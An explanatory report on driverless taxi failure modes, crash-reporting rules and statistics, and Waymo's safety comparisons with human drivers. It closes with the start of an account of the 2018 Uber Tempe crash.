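# Self-Driving Car Failures at High Speed, in Unprotected Turns and in Blocked Roads, and How They Should Count in Judging Safety

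## How driverless cars drive and how their failures are reported

A driverless car does all of its own driving, from steering and braking to choosing when to turn, using hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS). In the United States, driverless cars are mainly taxis ordered through an app. The largest operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to published figures, Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than human drivers do, but driverless fleets still repeat certain mistakes.

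A fault mode is a repeatable way in which a driving system does the wrong thing in a particular kind of situation. Cars in a fleet share software, so if one makes a mistake at a certain kind of junction, others are likely to repeat it there. Four fault modes stand out in the record of 2025 and 2026. Driverless cars brake or stop without good reason on fast roads. They drive into freeway lanes that road crews or police have closed. They misjudge unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold it back. They also stall in the road, sometimes many at once, blocking other traffic.

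### Who operates them

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, its cars drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxi fleet is newer and smaller, with just over 1,300 vehicles in early December. Most are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 counted seven cities in those two states where Tesla's taxis carry no attendant (2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller American service, and several companies run fleets in China.

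For years Waymo kept its public service mostly on city streets. On November 12, 2025, it opened freeway rides to selected passengers in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, at speeds up to the posted limit, often 65 mph. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) reports that Waymo had first driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests aboard, tested on closed courses, and simulated rare events such as motorcyclists riding between lanes. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" with no human as a backup. A year later, Waymo suspended all its freeway service after a California ban. The service then covered freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*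 (2026).

### One decision, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a driverless taxi is doing 65 mph in the right-hand lane of a freeway, and a van is stopped ahead, half on the shoulder and half in the lane. The taxi covers 29 meters every second. Braking at a comfortable rate, which slows it by 3 meters per second each second, it needs about 140 meters to stop, so the system has to decide early whether to slow down, move left or carry on. To decide, it repeats the same series of steps many times a second.

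A driverless car first works out where it is by comparing sensor readings with a stored map of lanes, signs and speed limits. Waymo's fifth-generation system, for example, combines 29 cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a crew has closed a lane but the map still shows it as open, the car may head into it at full speed unless a later step overrides the map. An error about the car's position can cause a more abrupt failure. In October 2021 a test car belonging to the Chinese-American company Pony.ai hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the crash to a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and the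 car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

The next step is detection, in which software sorts the sensor readings into objects and gives each one a label, a position and a speed. If it detects the van late, the taxi brakes late and hard, or hits it. The software can also mistake a reflection or a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle, which is one cause of phantom braking, or braking for a hazard that is not there. Engineers have to trade these errors against each other, because a setting that catches more real obstacles also tends to produce more false ones. The software may also label every cone in a row correctly without recognizing that together they close the lane.

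The prediction software then estimates where everything around the taxi will go over the next few seconds. The van might pull out, and a car in the left lane might leave a gap. If the software wrongly predicts that the van is about to move, the taxi brakes, which looks like phantom braking to the driver behind. In a left turn, the dangerous error is predicting that an oncoming car will slow down when it won't, because the taxi then turns across its path.

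The planner uses those forecasts to compare possible paths and speeds, then picks one by weighing the risk of collision against traffic law, comfort and progress. It can fail even when the earlier stages have worked correctly. If every way around an obstacle breaks some rule, such as crossing a solid line, the planner may find no acceptable path, and the car stays stopped behind an obstacle that a human driver would have gone around. Finally, the control software converts the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure. Errors at this stage look like weaving, jerky braking or a stop that overshoots the line.

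Some developers, including Tesla, train one large neural network to do most of this work, which makes it harder to trace a mistake to any one step. Even when the steps are separate, a sudden stop on a freeway could come from a false detection, a bad forecast or a planner that can't find a path. Bystanders can count such stops but can rarely tell what caused them. Finding the part that failed requires the company's own logs, and repairing the wrong part leaves the fault in place.

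### When the car cannot continue

A driverless system's operating domain is the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its maker designed it to drive or a regulator allows it to drive. When the car meets something it cannot handle, or the system fails, nobody is at the wheel to take over, so the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Its safety depends on where the car stops. A stopped car is a nuisance at the curb of a quiet street but an obstacle in a live freeway lane, where traffic arrives at 29 meters a second. California's rules of April 2026 require manufacturers to describe how their cars reach this condition, as well as a cruder controlled stop for when the system has failed too badly to reach it.

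Often the car first gets remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer queries from the car or suggest a path while its software keeps driving. California distinguishes these assistants from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. Such help is routine. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops for Waymo in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

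### Why supervised cars are a separate case

Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human keeps watching and stays responsible. The engineering body SAE classifies this as Level 2 automation, and a taxi that needs no driver within its operating domain as Level 4. US crash-reporting rules treat Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, even when a prototype has a safety operator on board.

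The crash record of a supervised car reflects the system and the human together. A system that makes a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles can have a clean record if its drivers are alert enough, but it would crash with an empty driver's seat. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, often on easy stretches of highway. So a low crash rate under supervision is weak evidence of how the software would do alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also says companies have in the past filed driver assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS) and the reverse. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December 2026, but Kothari could not establish whether the total mixes supervised and unsupervised driving, so dividing Tesla's driverless crashes by it would give a rate that means very little.

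### Federal crash reports, investigations and recalls

NHTSA sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that those standards mostly assume a human driver. Self-driving software does not have to pass a federal driving test before it goes on the road, so the agency depends heavily on what it learns afterwards.

Crash reports come mainly from a duty set by NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and binds about a hundred named companies. They must report certain crashes if an automated driving system (ADS) or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For an ADS, the five-day deadline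 also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the ADS car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. For example, no report is due if another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage and no injury.

The order defines a crash as physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A driverless car can count as involved without touching anything. If it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, it is involved because its braking contributed to the crash. If everyone behind it stops in time, the company doesn't have to report anything under the order. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. An outsider would most want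 these fields when checking whether several crashes share a cause.

Crash reports, owner complaints and press stories can all lead to a defect investigation, in which NHTSA can demand much more information, including mileage. NHTSA investigated Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, over complaints of inappropriate hard braking and a series of rear-end collisions. It ended the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall. In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and provides a remedy. For driving software the remedy is usually an update, so a recalled car may never go to a garage. The law requires manufacturers to report a safety defect even if it has not caused a crash, so a recall can reveal a type of failure that is missing from the crash reports, but only after someone has concluded that the behavior is a defect.

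### What California adds

States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, and California requires more information than the federal government does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Since April 2026, a company has had to log 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get either driverless permit for ordinary-sized cars. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists milder measures the department can now also take, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather.

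A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether the cars may carry paying passengers. This split can leave a complaint unaddressed. San Diego's transit authority objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. CPUC staff approved the service, replying in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road.

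The DMV's new rules require companies to report mileage and "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at the same time. The rules also require reports of hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, defined as slowing at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). The company must name the kind of object that set off the braking. These braking reports are less useful as evidence on phantom braking than they could be, because they are required only for vehicles with a testing permit, and cars that carry the paying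 public under a deployment permit are exempt.

Police officers in California can also write a "notice of noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV, usually within 72 hours, but the rules set no specific penalty for receiving one.

### Events that nobody has to report

Many instances of the four fault modes end without contact, and those mostly fall outside these channels.

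| Event, with no crash | Federal crash report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed car brakes hard for nothing | None | None |
| A car drives into a closed lane | None | None, unless an officer writes a notice |
| A car turns left and an oncoming driver has to swerve | None | None, unless an officer writes a notice |
| A car stalls in a lane until someone retrieves it | None | DMV immobilization report |
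| A car stalls in a lane and moves off after remote advice | None | Only the CPUC's count of remote assistance stops |

The right-hand column does nothing for Texas or Florida, where most of Tesla's robotaxis are.

NHTSA considered widening its order but declined. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, it responded to fourteen public comments, several of which asked for more data. The agency said that near-miss reports would add to the burden on companies, and that the order is an early-warning tool, never meant to support like-for-like comparisons between systems. For the same reason, it will not require companies to report their total mileage. California does collect mileage, but none of these channels records how often a fleet meets the situations in which particular faults occur, such as how many unprotected left turns it made or how many closed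 lanes it came upon.

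## What average crash rates show and what they miss

Anyone with a fleet's crash reports and mileage can work out its average crash rate, and Waymo publishes both. Its latest comparison with human drivers, released on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
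|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common. The main reductions have barely changed since the end of 2025, when they were 82% for injury crashes and 83% for airbag crashes over about 170 million miles.

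In its announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and estimated that its cars had avoided 841 injury crashes. That number is the difference between the roughly 182 injury crashes its cars had and the 1,023 it estimated average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The size of the claimed benefit therefore depends on how Waymo estimated the human figure.

### Building the human benchmark

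A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use and excludes freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the first 56.7 million miles, and the company still uses it.

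A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Dividing the number of human crashes by total miles would therefore make a fleet that drives exactly like humans look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

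Police never hear about many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. But Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and the reduction there is also 82%, so the correction cannot explain most of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

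Waymo also adjusts for geography. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the company weights the human crash rate toward the areas where its taxis drive most. It cannot do the same for night driving because it has no data on human mileage by hour of the day. This probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet does proportionally about four times as much overnight driving as the average person, and crash rates are higher late at night.

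Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. It excludes crashes involving its cars waiting in legal parking spaces. It also excludes crashes that one of its cars may have helped to cause without being touched, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps Waymo's figures comparable with the police records, but leaves out one way a badly placed stop can hurt people.

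The comparison no longer includes minor-damage crashes. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that the federal reporting rules of June 2025 made including them impossible, because no data on human drivers follow the same uneven thresholds for small crashes.

### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested the result in a different way. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving various companies' vehicles would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

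That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all reportable crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the method doesn't require estimating how many crashes humans conceal, and its injury result is almost the same as Waymo's own.

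The two studies are much further apart on San Francisco's human drivers. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The underreporting correction explains a small part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS team covered the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure toward the streets its taxis use. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the higher benchmark and 47% below the lower one. Public data can therefore support both "ten times safer" and "twice as safe", depending on which human drivers are used for comparison.

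Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police records. Waymo reports that a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. When the researchers compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment accounts for little of the difference. This study is a weaker check than the IIHS study because Waymo took part in it.

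In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), University of Michigan engineer Henry Liu points out that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The IIHS data support his point, since even with freeways removed, about a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's 64 did. The benchmark therefore includes a lot of fast driving that Waymo's cars were not doing.

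Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger, and 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. This must lower the injury count somewhat, but it cannot be the main reason for the reduction in injuries, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

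I think the surface-street result survives these objections, with the exact percentage in some doubt.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

There is much less evidence for other companies. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes by Tesla's Austin robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. That is about four times Tesla's own figure for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But the 14 include a robotaxi backing into something at 1 mph, a kind of contact many drivers never report. Tesla also withholds the written account of every crash, so outsiders can't sort the crashes as the IIHS team did for Waymo.

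Injury crashes would make a better comparison, but there have been too few to give a precise rate. Tesla reported two in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Two in 800,000 miles is 2.5 per million miles, a little below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9 per million, so the fleet could be far safer than human drivers or nearly three times as dangerous. These figures date from early 2026, and Tesla has since expanded without publishing a clear count of its driverless miles.

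Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver aboard, but it reported too little mileage to calculate a rate. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

### What happened in 78 serious crashes

A crash rate does not show how crashes happen. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag, selected from the reports Waymo filed between August 15, 2025 and March 16, 2026. The fleet probably drove over 100 million miles during the period when these crashes happened.

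In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Of those Waymos, 24 were stopped at a stop sign or red light, 13 were moving, six were yielding, four had stopped for a passenger, and one was in a line of stopped cars. In another 12 crashes, someone hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In one of these, on US 101 in October 2025, a driver trying to pass a stopped Waymo hit a pickup truck.

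In the remaining four, the blame was mixed or unclear. A Waymo in Scottsdale ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. In Palo Alto, a cyclist rode into a Waymo that had stopped in a crosswalk. In Phoenix, a car hit a Waymo that had braked for a dog. In Santa Monica, a Waymo struck a child near a school after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph.

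The review concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place or for too long. It relies on accounts written by Waymo, which has little reason to dwell on its own cars' part in a crash. Even so, a couple of the rear-end crashes may have followed phantom braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

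Waymo's breakdown by crash type is consistent with this. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, a 96% reduction. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the benchmark's injury crashes and nearly half of Waymo's.

Most of the improvement in rear-end crashes comes from Waymos hitting the vehicle ahead less often. Teoh and colleagues found that they did so 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often, but that estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. These figures show no sign that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than human drivers are. But this is where robotaxis have improved least, and it is where needless braking would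 show up.

### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a record without any can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, independently of one another. The chance of none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. So if a fleet has no fatal crashes in *n* miles, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

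Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, close to the one per 80 million that Zipper cites. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) without a single death to show that it is no worse. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, which made this type of calculation famous in 2016, concluded that proof could take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". The larger figures arise because showing that a fleet is somewhat better takes many more miles than showing that it is no worse. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that it is better takes around 5 billion miles.

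Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles. By January 2026, they had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that one fatal crash per 64 million miles is a higher death rate than the average American driver's.

That comparison has two weaknesses. Two fatal crashes are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The national figure also counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's counts fatal crashes involving its cars. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the cities IIHS studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeway, or one every 45 million miles. By that measure Waymo's record was slightly better, but it covers far too few miles to establish whether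 its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Each death raises the mileage a fleet needs. For illustration only, the freeway row below uses an assumed death rate per mile of half the overall rate.

| Human rate to match, per 100 million miles | No fatal events | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 deaths, all roads | 250 million miles | 395 million | 525 million |
| 2.2 fatal-crash involvements, city roads without freeways | 136 million | 215 million | 286 million |
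| 0.6 deaths, freeways (assumed) | 500 million | 790 million | 1.05 billion |

In June 2026 the California State Assembly still counted only two deaths in all the reports that driverless car companies had filed since 2021. If that count held to the end of the month, Waymo's 271 million miles were just short of the 286 million it needed to show parity on city roads. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

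No comparable proof is in sight for freeways. Human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on safer roads, so it takes more miles to show that driverless cars do better. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage, but if it had driven 20 million freeway miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, 25 times the assumed human rate. Even if every driverless mile in Waymo's comparison had been on a freeway, with no deaths, the total would be only about half the mileage required in the table.

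Injury rates are far easier to measure than death rates. Humans have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so less than a million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. It should therefore be possible to compare injuries on freeways long before deaths, and Waymo says it plans to separate freeways from other roads once it has driven enough miles.

### How a good average can contain a bad fault

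A fleet's average over all miles can look excellent even when the fleet does worse than human drivers in one kind of situation. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles on roads where human drivers would cause four injuries per million miles in every situation. In ordinary driving, which makes up 90% of its miles, the fleet causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would. In the other 10%, it causes 50% more.

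| Hypothetical fleet | Miles | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 90 million | 360 | 72 |
| Difficult situations | 10 million | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 million | 400 | 132 |

The total is 67% below the human figure, and a company could truthfully report that. But nearly half of the fleet's injuries come from a tenth of its driving, where passengers would be safer with a human driver. An average can hide a rarer fault even more. If the fleet were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in 1% of its miles and 80% safer in the rest, it would still average 70% fewer injuries than human drivers.

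Waymo's average injury rate is 18% of the human one, which rules out a common and serious fault on the roads the average covers but hardly limits how serious a rare fault could be. If human risk were equal everywhere, a situation that made up 10% of Waymo's miles could be at most 1.8 times as dangerous as with a human driver, even if every injury happened there. For a situation that made up 1% of its miles, the limit is 18 times.

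Separating crashes by type gives some evidence about left turns across traffic. Crashes during these turns should mostly be counted among Waymo's intersection crashes, and only 15 of those involved injuries in 271 million miles, so a left-turn fault that often causes injury is unlikely. The crash counts don't show how many turns forced an oncoming driver to brake or swerve, or whether the risk per turn is concentrated at certain junctions.

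### Harm outside the count

Waymo's comparison leaves out events that end without a crash, including near misses. A car can repeatedly enter a closed freeway lane at speed and add nothing to the injury rate unless it hits and injures someone. Near-miss measures are designed to capture such events.

It also leaves out injuries in crashes where nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo correctly says that its data include collisions with a Waymo that stops unexpectedly in the road, but they don't include the US 101 crash, because the SUV trying to pass the Waymo hit a pickup truck instead. A company may never learn of a similar crash if it happens after the company's car has driven on.

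Crash rates also leave out the delays driverless cars cause, even to a person in an ambulance. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told state regulators that driverless cars had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours, and warned that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total. According to the California State Assembly, the state's motor vehicle department learned of such stoppages only from social media and news reports.

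### When one fault belongs to every car

The rule of three, like Waymo's confidence intervals, assumes that crashes are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. This is roughly true for human drivers, since a drunk driver in Phoenix has no effect on drivers in Austin. But driverless cars share software and therefore its faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a fault that might cause Waymo's cars to drive into freeway construction zones at speed.

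Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many vehicles fail together because they share software, a map, a network or a trigger. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, many Waymos froze at intersections across the city. At the start of April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped throughout Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

Clustering of this sort weakens the statistics more for deaths than for injuries. If crashes came in groups of five, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The upper end of the confidence interval would rise to about 240 crashes, still 76% below the benchmark, so the injury result would hold. For deaths, a record of *n* miles with none limits the rate of fatal *episodes* to 3/*n* per mile. If each episode killed five people, the limit on deaths would be 15/*n*, and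 it would take five times as many miles to establish the same limit as when each episode kills one person.

Software updates cause a related problem. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software change, because miles driven on the old version may not show how safe the new one is. Waymo objects that splitting up its record makes each part statistically weaker. For injury crashes, this is not much of an obstacle at the fleet's present size. The fleet averaged nearly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that mileage, the benchmark rate would produce about 63 injury crashes a month and Waymo's own rate about 11, so a month of driving would be enough to detect a large increase in Waymo's rate. For deaths, a reset after each update would prevent the evidence from ever accumulating.

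### The case for the average

Defenders of averages can reasonably reply that people film stalled robotaxis but can't film crashes that were avoided. A list of faults also includes only the harm a fleet has done, so a total is needed to weigh that harm against the harm avoided. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he added that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deadly record of human drivers.

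For injuries on city streets, this reply holds up well even after allowing for the no-contact crashes that the count omits. Two of the 78 serious crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. If the omitted crashes were as numerous as all of Waymo's recorded injury crashes, the fleet's total would double to about 364, still 64% below the benchmark. Human drivers also cause crashes without contact, so a fair count would raise the human benchmark too.

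The reply is wrong to claim that the average counts every harm. The average doesn't count blocked ambulances, and it includes no freeway miles. It also doesn't show which fault engineers should repair, or whether next month's software will still have it. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough through a separate review of possible hazards before each release, and uses the crash record only as a check afterwards.

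## Braking and stopping at highway speed

The same braking mistake does more damage on a freeway than on a city street, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only city streets. A driverless car may brake hard for nothing and be hit from behind, brake too late for a real hazard, or stop as designed but in a lane where other drivers don't expect a stationary car. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it finishes a repair, so the Waymo freeway cases here date from before that pause.

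### What half a second costs

During the reaction time *t* before its brakes come on, a car keeps its original speed *v* and travels *vt*. Braking to a stop at a steady rate *a* then takes a further *v*²/2*a*. At 65 mph, or 29 meters per second, hard braking at 8 meters per second squared takes 53 meters. At 30 mph, the same braking takes 11 meters, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

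Suppose a driverless taxi traveling at 65 mph brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there and comes to a complete stop. The driver behind is following at 1.5 seconds, takes 2.0 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need 53 meters to stop once they start braking, but the driver behind starts half a second too late. The second car travels 14.5 meters in that half second, so it is 14.5 meters short of the distance it needs to stop. It hits the taxi at √(2 × 8 × 14.5), or about 15 meters per second (34 mph).

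| | At 30 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the cars | 20 meters | 44 meters |
| Distance the second driver covers before braking | 27 meters | 58 meters |
| Braking distance of each car | 11 meters | 53 meters |
| Speed at impact | 23 mph | 34 mph |

The freeway collision has a little more than twice the energy of the slower one. It is also harder to anticipate, because a freeway driver who can see open road ahead of the taxi has no reason to expect it to stop, whereas city drivers expect the car in front to stop at lights and crosswalks.

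Braking late can do as much harm as braking unnecessarily. If the taxi had barely enough room to stop for a real obstacle and braked half a second late, it would also be 14.5 meters short of the room it needed and would hit the obstacle at 34 mph. If it braked a full second late, it would hit at 48 mph. Engineers therefore can't protect the driver behind simply by making the software slower to brake.

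### How sure the software should be

Designers have to choose how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes. Let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real, given the sensor readings. Let *F* be the expected harm from braking when there is no obstacle, and *M* the expected harm from failing to brake for a real one. Braking does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*).

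If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake when there is a 1% chance that the obstacle is real. If a motorcyclist close behind makes the false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 9%. The best threshold therefore depends on what is behind the car as well as what is in front, so no fixed threshold will be right on both an empty road and a crowded one.

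Low thresholds produce many false alarms because real obstacles are rare and the software checks for them constantly. A system that checks ten times a second makes about 550 checks per mile at 65 mph. If one check in a million wrongly finds an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 1,800 miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's, driving 17 million miles a month, would brake unnecessarily more than 9,000 times a month if all those miles were on freeways.

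Waiting for several readings to agree removes brief flickers in the data, but it does little about a shadow that looks like an obstacle in every reading. The car also travels another 14.5 meters during each half second of waiting.

Deciding whether to brake is harder when an object is far away. A comfortable stop from 65 mph takes about 140 meters. At that distance, an object half a meter wide spans a fifth of a degree and covers about an eighth as many camera pixels as it would at 50 meters. The evidence improves as the car approaches, but by the time it is good enough to decide, the car can stop in time only by braking hard.

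Closing speed matters for the same reason. A taxi at 65 mph that comes up behind a car doing 55 mph has to slow by only 10 mph, and the gap shrinks by only about 3 meters during comfortable braking, so its software can wait before deciding to brake. For a stationary object, it must decide when the object is farthest away and the evidence is weakest. Freeways also have many stationary objects that a car should pass at full speed, such as sign gantries, bridges and vehicles parked on the shoulder.

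Engineers must also decide what the car should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of real obstacles and each report a false one in 0.1% of readings, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.25% of real ones but has about twice as many false alarms as it would with one sensor. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, false alarms fall to one in a million readings, but misses rise to nearly 10%. Real sensors do worse under either rule, because heavy rain or spray can cause errors in both at once.

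Braking in stages partly solves this problem. A car that brakes at 3 meters per second squared for one second slows by only about 7 mph, shows its brake lights to the driver behind, and gains time to check what is ahead.

### Uber's one-second pause

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, published a timeline of the software's decisions to a tenth of a second. The timeline shows what can happen when engineers guard heavily against false alarms.

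The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the software changed the label, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

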